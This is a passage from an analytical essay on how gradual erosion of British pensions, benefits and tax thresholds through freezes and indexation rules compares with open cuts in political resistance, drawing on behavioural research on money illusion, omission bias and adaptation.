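A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass most of the laws it wants, because the House of Lords can usually only delay its bills. So when a benefit loses value for years, ministers have normally wanted or accepted the loss. That makes Britain a better place than the United States to compare how people react to slow erosion and to open cuts.

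### The pension after 1980

From 1975 the law required ministers to raise the state pension every year in line with earnings or prices, whichever had grown more, according to a briefing by the charity Age UK (2017). Margaret Thatcher's government ended the link with earnings in the Social Security Act 1980. From that November the pension only had to keep up with prices, as a minister later confirmed in Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament.

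If a pension grows more slowly than earnings, it shrinks as a share of them:

new share = old share × (growth of the pension ÷ growth of earnings)

An official table in Hansard (1996) puts the basic pension at £23.30 a week in November 1979, or 23.2% of average full-time earnings of £100.62. By April 1995 the pension was £58.85 and average earnings were £336.30, so the share was:

23.2% × (58.85 ÷ 23.30) ÷ (336.30 ÷ 100.62) = 17.5%

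The pension had lost a quarter of its value relative to earnings in about 15 years. After two decades at the same pace, it would have fallen to roughly 16% of earnings by the end of 1999. Its purchasing power hardly changed, though. Yearly figures in Hansard imply that between November 1979 and April 1989 the pension rose by 87%, prices by 90% and earnings by 134%.

The loss was hard to see at first. In November 1982 the pension was still worth 23.1% of average earnings. A minister told Parliament that pensions had risen by 68.5% since May 1979 and earnings by only 59.4% (Hansard, 1983). That period included the November 1979 increase, the last under the old rule. Measured from that increase, pensions had risen by 41.0% and earnings by 41.5%. Another minister declined to estimate what pensioners had lost because it would require "hypothetical assumptions" (Hansard, 1982).

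The annual savings grew as the gap widened, from £0.2 billion in 1980–81 to £10.9 billion in 1997–98, both in 1997–98 prices (Hansard, 1997). They total about £98 billion over 18 years, and half of that came in the last five, more than a decade after the vote that produced the savings.

### The 75p increase

Inflation was only 1.1% when the government set the pension for April 2000, so the weekly rate rose by 75p, from £66.75 to £67.50. The increase cost £370 million, according to Hansard (2000), and it preserved the pension's purchasing power.

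Pensioners were angry about the pension rise. The Independent's *Brown will woo 'grey vote' with £2 increase in pensions* reported that Labour MPs were inundated with complaints that it was "miserly". In *How to win over the pensioners*, the Labour MP Frank Field (2000) reported that pensioners were grateful for free television licences and help with winter fuel but called them "handouts" and wanted a "proper" pension increase. Parliament had shown less interest in pensions. In April a minister said that only one backbencher had attended a recent three-hour debate on pensions reform (Hansard, 2000).

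In November 2000 the Chancellor (finance minister), Gordon Brown, promised an extra £5 a week for single pensioners and £8 for couples. But as The Independent's *Pensions and earnings* pointed out, he did not restore the link between pensions and earnings. Conservatives were still using the 75p weekly pension rise of April 2000 against Labour in the 2017 election campaign, although Full Fact's *Pensions under Labour and the Conservatives* (2017) called 2000 an outlier.

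This episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge a payment mainly by comparing it with the last one, since by that measure pensioners had gained 75p. They must have used some other standard, perhaps wage growth or what they considered a respectable sum. In April 1989 the pension had risen by 6% while prices rose by 8%, so pensioners did worse in real terms, but they received an extra £2.45 a week. When inflation is high, a large cash increase can hide a real loss. The 75p increase was small because inflation was low, which made it easy to ridicule even though the index had worked as intended.

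### The triple lock

Pensioners' organisations had campaigned for the earnings link since 1980, and the Pensions Act 2007 provided for its return. The coalition government elected in 2010 went further with the "triple lock", which raises the pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5%. *Can the Chancellor escape his pensions triple lock*, by the pensions consultancy LCP, connects the 2.5% minimum to the 75p increase of April 2000, from which ministers had learned that they also needed to avoid very small increases. A 2.5% minimum would have made that increase about £1.67.

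In 2010 the basic pension was £97.65 a week. The National Pensioners Convention, a campaign group, calculates that it would have been £161.30 if the old link to earnings had survived. Age UK's *Triple lock and the State Pension* (2021) describes the triple lock as a response to a long fall in the pension's real value, but most of the loss was relative to earnings.

The triple lock made the pension grow faster than either prices or earnings. If prices rise by 6% and earnings by 2% in one year, and the reverse happens the next year, both rise by 8.1% over the two years. The pension rises by 6% twice, or 12.4% in total. The gain is permanent because the next increase starts from the higher amount. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS, 2023) estimated that the pension would have been around 11% lower if it had followed either prices or earnings since 2011.

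Ministers have suspended the triple lock only once. Lockdowns had distorted the earnings figures, which showed growth of about 8%, so Parliament passed a law to set aside the earnings link for 2022–23. The triple lock is only government policy, as Full Fact's *Has the government legislated to ‘adjust’ the state pension triple lock?* explains, but the law requires the pension to keep up with earnings, so ministers could not simply leave it unchanged.

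In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a less generous formula for raising the state pension from April 2030. The pension will rise by inflation or 2.5%, whichever is higher, and by more if it would otherwise lose value relative to earnings. In *Andy Burnham sets out plans for a new National Care Service*, the UK government estimates that this will save £15 billion a year by the end of the 2030s and £50 billion a year by 2050. It intends to spend the savings on social care. The government had not yet put the necessary legislation to Parliament when Full Fact reviewed the pledge.

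The plan resembles the 1980 change in some respects. No pensioner's payment goes down, the savings build up slowly, and the new rule starts only after the next general election. The 1980 rule let the pension fall steadily behind earnings, but the new one is meant to keep it near a record share of earnings.

### An open cut and a freeze in the same Budget

George Osborne's July 2015 Budget offers the closest comparison between an open cut and a slow one. Before that year's election, the Conservatives had promised to save £12 billion on social security without saying where the savings would come from. Two of Osborne's measures were each expected to save about £4 billion a year. One reduced tax credits, which topped up the incomes of low-paid workers and families with children. The other froze most working-age benefits, including tax credits, in cash terms for four years.

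Tax credits fell by 41p for each pound a family earned above a threshold. Osborne planned to raise that rate to 48p and, as the IFS set out after the Budget, to lower the threshold from £6,420 to £3,850. Channel 4 News' *George Osborne scraps controversial tax credit reforms* described a father of two who earned £15,700. On those earnings the reduction in tax credits would have gone from

(15,700 − 6,420) × 0.41 = £3,805

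to

(15,700 − 3,850) × 0.48 = £5,688

The family would have lost £1,883 a year. The lower threshold alone would have cost them £1,054. If typical losses lay between these amounts, a saving of £4 billion implies very roughly two to four million affected families.

The freeze spread a similar total over many more people. The Independent reported an IFS estimate that it would cost 13 million families an average of £260 a year. *Cut welfare while the sun is shining* (2015), a summary of the Budget by the public relations firm Portland, puts the expected saving at £4 billion a year by 2020–21.

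| | Tax credit cut | Four-year benefit freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving | £4 billion a year | £4 billion a year by 2020–21 |
| Families affected | Perhaps 2 to 4 million (calculated above) | 13 million |
| Loss per family | About £1,050 to £1,900 a year in the example | £260 a year on average |
| Timing of the loss | All at once, in April 2016 | In steps over four years |
| Outcome | Abandoned in November 2015 | Ran its full term to 2020 |

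Osborne defended the tax credit cut by pointing to a higher minimum wage. The IFS replied that it was "arithmetically impossible" for this to compensate most of the losers, since the higher minimum would add about £4 billion to gross pay while welfare spending fell by £12 billion. Conservative backbenchers and the opposition raised concerns, and the Lords voted to delay the cut until the government found a way to compensate low-paid workers. On 25 November Osborne dropped the cut, citing a £27 billion improvement in the public finances since July. The freeze still went ahead, as the consumer website MoneySavingExpert (2015) told its readers.

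The tax credit cut and the benefit freeze differed in more than speed, so their different outcomes are weaker evidence than they first appear that slow erosion meets less resistance. A family that expects to lose more than £1,000 next April has a much better reason to write to its MP than one that will lose £260 after four years. Pierson's argument about concentrated losses predicts the same result without reference to inaction or inflation. The tax credit cut also fell entirely on working families and weakened their incentive to work, which embarrassed a party that claimed to reward work. Procedure mattered too, because Osborne had put the tax credit cut into regulations, which the Lords can refuse to approve, and the freeze into a bill, on which the Commons can overrule them. Finally, better forecasts gave him enough money for one expensive reversal, and he used it on the measure that had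 caused him the most trouble.

The retreat was also less complete than it seemed, because the government kept its planned cuts to universal credit, the new benefit that was replacing tax credits. Existing claimants had transitional protection, so the loss fell on people who would claim later. *The devil is in the detail*, from the economic research institute NIESR, concluded that the government had delayed the cuts rather than fully undone them. ITV News' *George Osborne has achieved the savings he wanted* (2015) reported that new claimants would eventually receive £3.7 billion a year less, about what Osborne had hoped to save from tax credits. According to the IFS figures it cited, 2.6 million working families would lose an average of £1,600 a year compared with the old system, and 1.9 million would gain £1,400.

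These were enacted cuts with published savings, so they were not drift, but like drift they reduced nobody's current payment. A new claimant in 2019 had no earlier, higher award to compare with the one on offer. The same Budget limited support for children to the first two in a family, but only for later births. That limit outlasted four Conservative prime ministers, until Labour decided in November 2025 to lift it. An open cut can evidently last a long time if existing recipients keep their money.

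### Frozen tax thresholds

Inflation can raise taxes in the same way that it reduces benefits. British workers pay no income tax on their first £12,570 a year, the personal allowance, and most pay 40% on any income above £50,270. A Conservative government announced in 2021 that it would hold both thresholds at those levels. Although the rates stay the same, rising wages push more people over each threshold and make everyone above it pay tax on more of their income, which economists call fiscal drag.

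Labour promised in 2024 not to raise taxes on working people. In her first Budget that October, Chancellor Rachel Reeves told MPs that a longer freeze on tax thresholds "would hurt working people", as reported in *UK’s Labour Swore It Wouldn’t Tax Workers* (2026) on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. A year later she needed more revenue and considered raising income tax rates. She ruled that out after a widespread backlash, according to Financial Reporter's *Budget*, and extended the freeze by three years instead. Her successor, John Healey, kept the freeze in October 2026, and it is now due to end in April 2031.

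The extension alone should raise about £8 billion in 2029–30, according to official forecasts reported in *Autumn Budget 2025* (Partington, 2025). For the whole freeze, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, put the extra revenue at £26.8 billion for 2025–26, according to *Follow the numbers frozen personal tax thresholds* by the accountancy body ICAEW. By 2029–30 the OBR expects £56 billion a year, or about £1,330 per taxpayer, according to *The Reeves Freeze* by the investment platform AJ Bell. The £56 billion is about 14 times the annual saving Osborne gave up when he dropped the tax credit cut, before adjusting for inflation.

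With normal increases, the OBR estimates, the personal allowance would reach £17,470 in 2030–31 and the higher-rate threshold £70,370. A basic-rate taxpayer will therefore pay 20% on an extra £4,900, or £980 a year. Someone earning £70,370 will pay £5,000 more:

- With indexed thresholds: (70,370 − 17,470) × 20% = £10,580
- With frozen thresholds: (50,270 − 12,570) × 20% + (70,370 − 50,270) × 40% = £15,580

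The freeze will bring 5.2 million more people into income tax by then and 4.8 million more into the higher rate, according to the IFS's *Personal tax and benefits* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Income Tax Warning* reports an OBR forecast that 24% of taxpayers will pay a higher rate in 2030–31, up from 15% in 2021–22.

Newspapers and opposition politicians have attacked this "stealth tax" for years. But a worker who gets a raise usually still takes home more each month after the extra tax, whereas a higher tax rate can reduce take-home pay from one month to the next. The government can also still say, as HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) did, that it "rejects broad-based tax rises", while the OBR expected tax to pass its historical high as a share of the economy in 2027–28 and named income tax and National Insurance, the payroll tax, as the largest reason.

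The triple lock will raise the full new state pension to £13,036 in 2027–28, £466 above the frozen personal allowance. A pensioner with no other income would owe 20% of the excess, or £93. Davies explains in *State pension recipients with the lowest incomes given new tax-free allowance* that Healey's Budget created a special allowance to cancel this bill. LBC's *Healey to ensure state pension is not taxed for poorest* put the cost at up to £200 million a year by 2030. A worker on £13,036 receives no such relief and pays the £93. The difference is probably partly because pensioners who had never paid tax on the pension would have noticed a new bill, but it also reflects how carefully both parties treat pensioners.

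The freeze on fuel duty helps the public. The duty is a fixed sum per litre that is supposed to rise with prices, but governments have postponed the increase for 16 consecutive years. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) puts the total cost at £120 billion. Drivers would notice an increase at the pump, so ministers let inflation reduce fuel duty while it raises income tax through frozen thresholds, which people notice less.

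### The Winter Fuel Payment

Reeves also tried cutting a benefit openly. The Winter Fuel Payment gives most pensioner households £200 or £300 a year towards heating. In July 2024 she limited it to pensioners on means-tested benefits, which took it from about ten million people and was meant to save roughly £1.5 billion a year. The decision became one of the government's most unpopular, and many Labour MPs blamed it for lost votes. In June 2025 the government restored the payment to pensioners with incomes up to £35,000, which gave up most of the saving.

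The Winter Fuel Payment cut helps address a weakness in the 2015 comparison. The tax credit cut and the benefit freeze affected overlapping groups, but the tax credit cut cost each family far more, so its size might explain the backlash. The Winter Fuel Payment cut took about as much from each loser as the freeze did, at least in cash terms, and affected a similar number of people. It still lasted less than a year, while the freeze lasted four. However, pensioners vote in large numbers and had recently been gaining from the triple lock, while many people on working-age benefits have little political influence. Both comparisons suggest that an open cut is harder to sustain than a freeze, but neither rules out other explanations.

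The November 2025 Budget paid for the government's retreat from open cuts partly by extending the freeze on tax thresholds. It increased spending by £11 billion in 2029–30, which the OBR attributed mainly to that summer's reversals of welfare cuts and the end of the two-child limit. It also raised taxes by £26 billion, and the threshold freeze was the one measure the OBR singled out in its summary.

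### Whether an announced freeze is drift

A freeze can reasonably be called drift. The amount in the rules stays the same while prices and wages rise, and the loss grows without a new vote each year. Nobody decides exactly how large it will be. In the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), expected receipts were £17 billion a year higher on average than in the March forecast, largely because higher inflation would push up earnings and profits. The effect on a family with a frozen benefit is also the same as on an American worker earning $7.25 an hour.

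The argument against calling the tax threshold freeze drift is that drift requires the formal rules to stay the same, whereas Parliament suspended the rule that would have preserved the thresholds' value. ICAEW's *Budget freeze on personal allowance extended* (2025) explains that British legislation raises income tax thresholds with inflation every year, and that the previous government had to disapply it. The latest extension needs further legislation, which Deloitte's *Key income tax and National Insurance thresholds to remain frozen* expects in early 2028.

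A loss is drift if the policy would have lost value even if ministers and Parliament had done nothing. Otherwise, somebody decided to reduce it.

| Policy | What happens if nobody acts | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| American minimum wage since 2009 | It stays at $7.25 and loses value | Drift |
| State pension under the 1980 rule | It keeps up with prices and falls behind earnings | An open change of rule, then drift relative to earnings |
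| Tax thresholds from 2022 | They rise with inflation | A decision to raise tax |
| Fuel duty | It rises with inflation | Repeated decisions to cut a tax in real terms |

The 2015 benefit freeze is harder to classify, but it seems better described as a decision than as drift, even where inaction would have had the same effect. The law required ministers to raise most contributory and disability benefits with prices, but it only required them to review most other benefits each year, as the minister explained in Hansard in 1992. Ministers could therefore have let some of the frozen benefits erode by leaving them out of the yearly increase. Instead, they legislated for a four-year freeze in advance and counted the savings in the Budget.

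The result of the test also depends on the date from which it is applied. The Conservatives decided to freeze the tax thresholds in 2021. When Labour took office in July 2024, the law already kept them frozen until April 2028, and Labour would have had to act to end the freeze early. It could let the inherited policy run until then, much as American opponents of a higher minimum wage could rely on an old statute. Labour itself decided to extend the freeze to 2031.

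Most of the British evidence therefore concerns gradual losses that named ministers openly chose, with published savings. It is less informative about losses that nobody chose. The freezes survived even though voters could easily have traced them to a particular Chancellor.

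## Why gradual losses provoke less resistance than cuts

The British freezes show that gradual losses can meet little resistance even when people know who is responsible. Psychologists and economists have suggested that people may judge a payment by its nominal amount, excuse harm that comes from inaction, or get used to having less. Much of the evidence comes from studies of employers, house sales and a hypothetical scenario about a tennis player, and political scientists have only partly tested whether voters judge governments in the same way.

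### Pay cuts and small raises

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, asked randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver to judge the conduct of invented firms. In one question, a company in a town with high unemployment and no inflation cut wages by 7%, and 62% of respondents called this unfair. In another, inflation was 12% and the company raised wages by 5%. Only 22% called that unfair, although real pay fell by almost as much:

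1.05 ÷ 1.12 = 0.9375, a loss of 6.25%

Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so none could compare them. The losses differ by less than one percentage point, too little to explain a 40-point difference in the answers.

A similar effect appears without any mention of inflation. When a small company cut wages by 10%, 61% of respondents called it unfair, but only 20% objected when a similar company withheld a 10% bonus. Kahneman and colleagues explain both results by the reference point against which people judge a change. People see a wage cut as a loss but a missing bonus as a missed gain, and they mind losses more. A benefit increase that a legislature fails to pass resembles the missing bonus. Because the company had paid its bonus every year, even a long habit of annual increases may protect recipients less than one would expect.

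The inflation questions also allow another interpretation, because respondents judged the company's conduct rather than how its workers fared. Someone could work out the real loss correctly and still find the conduct acceptable, since the company raised pay by 5% and did not cause the 12% inflation. In cases of policy drift, campaigners can rouse people who overlook the loss by pointing it out. But people who see the loss and blame it on inflation may not turn against the politicians who declined to update the benefit.

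### Money illusion

In *Money Illusion*, Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997) used that term for the tendency to think in nominal instead of real values. They surveyed travellers at Newark airport, shoppers in New Jersey and students at Princeton, and asked directly about people's welfare. One question described two workers with the same starting salary. The first got a 2% raise with no inflation and the second got 5% with 4% inflation, so the first gained about twice as much in real terms.

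Mees and Franses (2011), in *Are Chinese Individuals prone to Money Illusion?*, put the same questions to more than 400 people in Beijing, mostly economics students and the rest employees of the technology company Alibaba. They printed the American results beside their own:

| Question | American sample | Beijing sample |
|---|---|---|
| Which worker is doing better in economic terms? | 71% chose the first | 82% chose the first |
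| Which worker is happier? | 64% chose the second | 61% chose the second |
| Which worker is more likely to leave for another job? | 65% chose the first | 65% chose the first |

Most respondents could therefore work out who was better off when the question mentioned economics, but they ignored that calculation when they imagined how the workers felt and what they would do. A later replication by Ziano and colleagues found an effect of about the original size for this question. FORRT's *Money Illusion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the replication as successful.

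Money illusion was less consistent in questions about house sales. One owner sold for 23% less than the purchase price after prices overall had fallen by 25%, a small real gain. Another sold for 23% more than the purchase price after prices had risen by 25%, a small real loss. Among the Americans, 48% ranked the second sale as the best deal and 37% the first. In Beijing, 12% chose the second and 64% the first. Mees and Franses point out that neither sample represents its country, and economics students have more practice thinking about inflation than most benefit recipients do.

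Both workers in the salary question gained in real terms, so the answers do not show that people overlook a real loss. They do suggest that attention matters more than ability. People who can calculate a real value when asked can be persuaded by a campaign that does the calculation for them. Organisations also rely less on intuition, because a union or a pensioners' group can employ someone to compare benefits with prices every year, whereas unorganised recipients have to notice the difference themselves.

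### Harm by inaction

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm more leniently when it results from inaction. Spranca, Minsk and Baron demonstrated it in 1991 with a story about John, a club tennis player who will face a much better opponent in a final. John knows the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while the opponent orders it. John's intention and the opponent's stomach ache are the same in both versions. In a second story, a witness to a car accident wants to protect the guilty driver and either lies to the police or says nothing.

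Participants in the original experiment read every version of each story, so critics suspected that the effect might depend on comparing them. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment with 313 Americans, showing each person only one version of each story. Participants still judged the harmful action more immoral than staying silent, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a random reader of the action version would judge John more harshly than a random reader of the silent version about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

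*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.14 to 0.77). Some tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results, although the effect survived most corrections. It was also stronger for moral judgements than for people's own decisions. The bias is probably real, but a difference of this size only makes criticism milder.

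Omission bias may be weaker still when the person who fails to act has a duty to the victim. For example, people may blame a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer almost as much as one who pushed the swimmer in. Yeung, Yay and Feldman's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an early presentation of a meta-analysis, listed high responsibility for the victim among the conditions that might weaken the effect. The 2022 meta-analysis found some indication that responsibility mattered but had too few studies to settle the question. Many voters probably think that a government has such a duty to pensioners and disabled people, so experiments with strangers may overstate how much omission bias protects ministers from blame.

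Leniency towards inaction also depends on perceived intent. Jamison and colleagues found that participants saw characters who stayed silent as less of a cause of the harm, and as intending it less, than characters who acted, although the stories gave both the same motive. Participants who perceived more intent and causation judged the behaviour more severely. Evidence that a particular group deliberately blocked an update should therefore reduce the leniency. Omission bias applies better to an American Senate leader who never schedules a vote than to a British minister who announces a freeze.

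### How people get used to a loss

Reference points change over time. Kahneman and colleagues wrote that a wage or price serves as a standard of fairness because it is normal, "not necessarily because it is just". They added that people tend to accept any stable state of affairs eventually, at least in the sense that alternatives no longer come readily to mind. In *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky (2018) found experimental evidence that people use their own experience of a market as a reference point when they judge a price.

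Newcomers have no earlier experience to compare with. In another question in the 1986 survey, a photocopying shop paid its employee $9 an hour while other small shops had begun to hire similar workers for $7. When the owner cut the employee's wage to $7, 83% of respondents called it unfair. When the employee instead left and the owner paid the replacement $7, only 27% did. If a tenth of a programme's recipients leave each year and are replaced, only 28% of the original group remain after 12 years. The others never received the benefit at its old value, so turnover can weaken resistance even if nobody's personal reference point has moved.

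None of this work establishes how long people take to accept a lower income, because laboratory experiments are short and a telephone survey does not follow people over time. Some grievances last a long time, as the dispute over the 75p increase in the British pension did.

### A model of the felt loss

A simple calculation can show how much adaptation explains. Suppose a benefit loses 30 units of value, either all at once or by 2.5 a year for 12 years. Recipients compare it with a reference point, which closes half the gap between itself and reality each year. The gap that they feel is:

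felt gap this year = this year's new loss + ½ × last year's felt gap

| Year | Felt gap after a sudden loss of 30 | Felt gap during a loss of 2.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 13, after the erosion has stopped | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Sum over all years | 60 | 60 |

The felt gap peaks six times as high with the sudden loss but lasts longer with the gradual one, and the felt gaps add up to 60 in both cases. Loss aversion raises both totals equally, so if a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, each total doubles to 120.

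Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and which introduced loss aversion, even suggests that people should resent the gradual loss more. It assumes that each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. If the distress in a given year is the square root of the felt gap, total distress is about 19 for the sudden loss and 31 for the gradual one.

A threshold for protest would explain the quiet response to gradual losses. Suppose recipients protest only in years when the felt gap exceeds 10. The sudden loss then causes two years of protest, and the gradual loss causes none. Such a threshold could exist for two reasons. Prices and household bills fluctuate anyway, so people may not notice a small additional loss. Protest also takes time and money, so people who do notice may still decide that writing to a representative or joining a campaign is not worth the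 trouble. This second reason would apply even to people with no psychological biases.

Thresholds also affect how many people protest together. If some people act at a gap of 4 and others only at 20, a sudden loss of 30 prompts all of them to act in the same year. The gradual loss never prompts anyone with a threshold above 5 to act. The few who do act, and politicians, may conclude that nobody else cares.

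The result depends on how quickly people adapt. If the reference point closes only a tenth of the gap each year, the gradual loss passes the threshold of 10 in the fifth year and reaches about 18 in the twelfth. The result also depends on what people compare the benefit with. A pensioner who compares the pension with current wages does not adapt to its decline, because wages keep moving. Kahneman and colleagues noted that people are most likely to disagree about fairness when more than one reference point is available. Campaigners can supply another reference point by publishing what a benefit would be worth today if the government had updated it.

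### Whether voters punish hidden cuts

To blame a politician, voters also need to know what they would otherwise have received and who prevented it. In *Policy instruments and welfare state reform*, Jensen, Arndt and colleagues (2018) use political scientist R. D. Arnold's idea of a causal chain that runs from a fall in living standards to a policy and then to particular politicians. Voters can see the whole chain when a benefit is openly cut, but they have to work out most of it when the loss comes from policy drift.

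Politicians behave as if they expect voters to follow visible chains more easily. Jensen and colleagues coded 1,030 changes to pensions and unemployment benefits in Britain, Denmark, Finland and Germany between 1974 and 2014. They classed a change in the nominal benefit as highly visible. At the other extreme they put changes to indexation and to the assessment base, meaning the earnings from which a benefit is calculated. For pensions, governments mostly used visible changes to give and technical ones to take away:

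| Country | Nominal pension changed: share of expansions relative to share of cuts | Technical rules changed: share of cuts relative to share of expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than 3 times | 1.8 times, for the four least visible kinds of rule |
| Denmark | 4.2 times | 22% of cuts changed the assessment base, and no expansion did |
| Finland | 2.4 times | 1.7 times, for indexation and the assessment base |
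| Germany | 1.9 times | 1.4 times, for indexation and the assessment base |

British governments were much more open about cutting support for the unemployed. About 21% of those cuts reduced the nominal benefit, and another 43% imposed tougher requirements to prepare for or seek work. Unemployment benefits are less popular than pensions, so ministers risked less by cutting them openly and may sometimes have wanted credit for doing so.

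These figures describe what politicians do, and politicians may be wrong about voters. Jensen and colleagues left it to later research to test whether hidden cuts lose a government fewer votes. They also concede that classing a rule as visible or invisible is partly arbitrary. Because they counted changes in law, their data do not count a year without an update to a benefit as a cut.

*Risky business?* (Lee, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) compared legislated changes to pensions and unemployment benefits with opinion polls, going back to 1946 in Britain and 1957 in Denmark. After allowing for the economy and the government's time in office, it found that one pension cutback lowered support for a British government by about 1.2 percentage points in the following year, and one cutback in unemployment protection lowered it by about 0.6 points. In Denmark, a pension cutback lowered support by about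 0.4 points, and there was no clear loss after a cutback in unemployment benefits.

British governments could also offset the support they lost from a cutback by expanding the same programme in the same year. An expansion roughly cancelled the effect of a pension cutback and more than cancelled the effect of a cutback in unemployment protection. Lee and colleagues concluded that voters rewarded expansions about as much as they punished cutbacks, which raises doubts about how far loss aversion shapes political support. Voters may still feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, even if that did not show in these polls.

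The estimates are less precise than they look. The British results with full controls rest on 53 years of data, and the standard errors are based on only two groups of years, one for each governing party, which is far too few for reliable significance tests. The researchers also counted a cut in the nominal benefit and a less generous indexation rule as one cutback each, so their results show that cutbacks can reduce support, but not whether hidden cutbacks reduce it less.

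Earlier studies had found little consistent punishment of governments for cutbacks. Most of them measured cutbacks by the replacement rate, which is a benefit as a percentage of an average worker's wage. Lee and colleagues object that this rate falls whenever wages rise faster than benefits, even if no politician has decided anything. This is a defect in a study of legislation but useful in a study of policy drift, because the older research measured some erosion that nobody had voted for, and voters seldom seem to have punished governments for it.

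The older studies only weakly support the idea that governments escape punishment for drift. Replacement rates fall when wages grow quickly, and voters tend to reward governments for a growing economy. The studies also overlooked cuts in how long people could receive a benefit, and some counted expansions as no change. Any of these problems could have hidden a real reaction from voters.

Voters may also notice a cut and accept what they get in return. In *Giving less by doing more?*, a study of 18 rich countries, Jensen, Knill and colleagues argued that governments introduce new policies partly to compensate the losers from a reform and partly to obscure its cuts. If so, people who do not protest may still have noticed the loss.

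Polls also leave out interest groups, which Pierson (1996) counted with voters among the main obstacles to cuts. In *Dismantling the Welfare State? after Twenty-five years*, Jensen, Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer were struck by how little of the theory in Pierson's original book anyone had tested. A better experiment would show some voters a benefit freeze and others an open cut of equal real value over the same number of years, then record whether they noticed the loss, whom they blamed and whether they acted on it. The wage questions of 1986 come close to the first half of this design, but they concerned an employer and a single year.

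### The anger about inflation

When American prices rose by 8.5% in the year to July 2022, people noticed and were angry, even though inflation has features that should make a loss hard to see. It leaves nominal incomes alone, no single actor causes it, and nobody votes for it. In 2024 the governing parties lost power in both the United States and Britain, and inflation was widely thought to be one of the reasons.

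A strong version of money illusion cannot account for this, because people evidently do connect inflation with a loss of purchasing power. If they looked only at nominal incomes, a worker with a 5% raise would have been content. *Low Pass-Through from Inflation Expectations to Income Growth Expectations* (Hajdini, Knotek and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a large representative survey of American consumers, that only about 20% of an increase in expected inflation carried over into expected income growth. Someone who raises their inflation forecast from 2% to 7% therefore expects their income to grow by only one percentage point more, leaving them four points worse off than they expected before.

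A weaker version of this argument still holds, because people think in nominal terms about prices as well as pay. A shopper who remembers last year's price of bread sees the new price as a loss, but sees a raise as a gain even if it only covers the higher price. If losses count twice as much as gains, a 5% raise and an 8% rise in prices feel like a loss of 11% (twice 8, minus 5), although the real loss is about 3%. Nominal thinking, which makes a frozen benefit look harmless, can therefore also make inflation feel worse than it is.

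The speed of the loss also made a difference. A fixed benefit loses about 2.9% of its value in a year at 3% inflation and about 7.8% at 8.5% inflation. In the model above, with a reference point that closes half the gap each year, losses of 2.9 a year never push the felt gap above 6, while losses of 7.8 a year push it past 10 in the second year. The threshold of 10 is invented, but with any threshold between these levels, moderate inflation would provoke little political resistance and fast inflation could provoke a backlash.

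Anger about prices did not automatically lead to pressure to update fixed amounts. The American federal minimum wage and the British tax thresholds both stayed frozen through the years of high inflation. Similarly, Hajdini and colleagues found that when workers expected more inflation, they became more likely to look for a better-paid job but no more likely to ask their employer for a raise. People may know they are losing out and still not press whoever could adjust the amount.

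### Gradualness, invisibility and inaction

Of the three features, inaction seems to matter least to how people react. The health insurance subsidies expired at the end of 2025 because Congress did nothing, but the loss came all at once and caused a long public fight. British ministers imposed the benefit freeze of 2015, yet it outlasted the sharper tax credit cut in the same Budget. Omission bias probably softens judgements of politicians who let a benefit erode, but the measured effect is moderate and may be smaller where they have a duty to the recipients. Inaction helps opponents of a policy more in legislatures with many veto points than with the public.

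Gradualness has better support as an explanation. When a loss is gradual, each year's loss is too small for people to notice or to think worth protesting. People also have time to get used to the lower amount, and new recipients replace those who remember the old one. Fast losses have provoked anger even when nobody chose to impose them, as inflation did after 2021. But there are few political comparisons, and none isolates the effect of gradualness.

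Slow losses can still provoke anger if they are plain to see. A government could cut a pension by 2.9% every January while prices stood still. In the model, this would feel the same as a frozen pension with 3% inflation, but answers to the 1986 survey suggest that people would find the yearly cuts much less fair. Keeping the nominal amount unchanged therefore probably reduces resistance more than gradualness alone does, most reliably when inflation is moderate and no organisation is tracking the real value.

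## When drift ends and when it continues

People may eventually resist a gradual loss. Americans did organise against the decline of health insurance, union rights and the minimum wage, but often decades later, and in state capitals or courts because Congress would not act. Galvin and Hacker tried to explain why the response takes this form and why it eventually changed some policies but not others.

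### How drift redirects its opponents

Their theory rests on four features of drift: the policy stays in force, its effects change, the new effects create new problems, and all this happens slowly and mostly out of sight.

Because the policy stays in force, supporters who want to restore its effect have to pass a law, while opponents only have to stop one. Supporters who lose in Congress can try the states, the courts or government agencies, but whatever they win there has to fit around the old policy. These workarounds are usually second-best, like the state employment laws that give workers individual rights but no power to bargain.

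Drift also hurts the organisations that grew up around the policy. A union that wins fewer contracts collects less in dues, so it has to find other members and money or shrink. The National Welfare Rights Organization failed to adapt and disbanded. Other defenders of cash aid lasted longer by widening their alliances, even to anti-abortion groups, which feared that denying aid for additional children would lead to more abortions.

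New groups form because the old ones serve some of the people hurt by drift badly. Worker centres organise people whom unions rarely reach. In health care, organisations of doctors and nurses campaigned for tax-financed insurance for everyone, while AARP, the large lobby for older Americans, supported reform only if it left its members' coverage alone. Old groups come into conflict with new ones partly because the old groups usually still have something to protect, and partly over money. Court rulings and state laws have reduced the fees that unions collect from non-members, leaving less for campaigns such as the Fight for $15. Some unions suspect newer organisations of taking voluntary contributions that the unions need.

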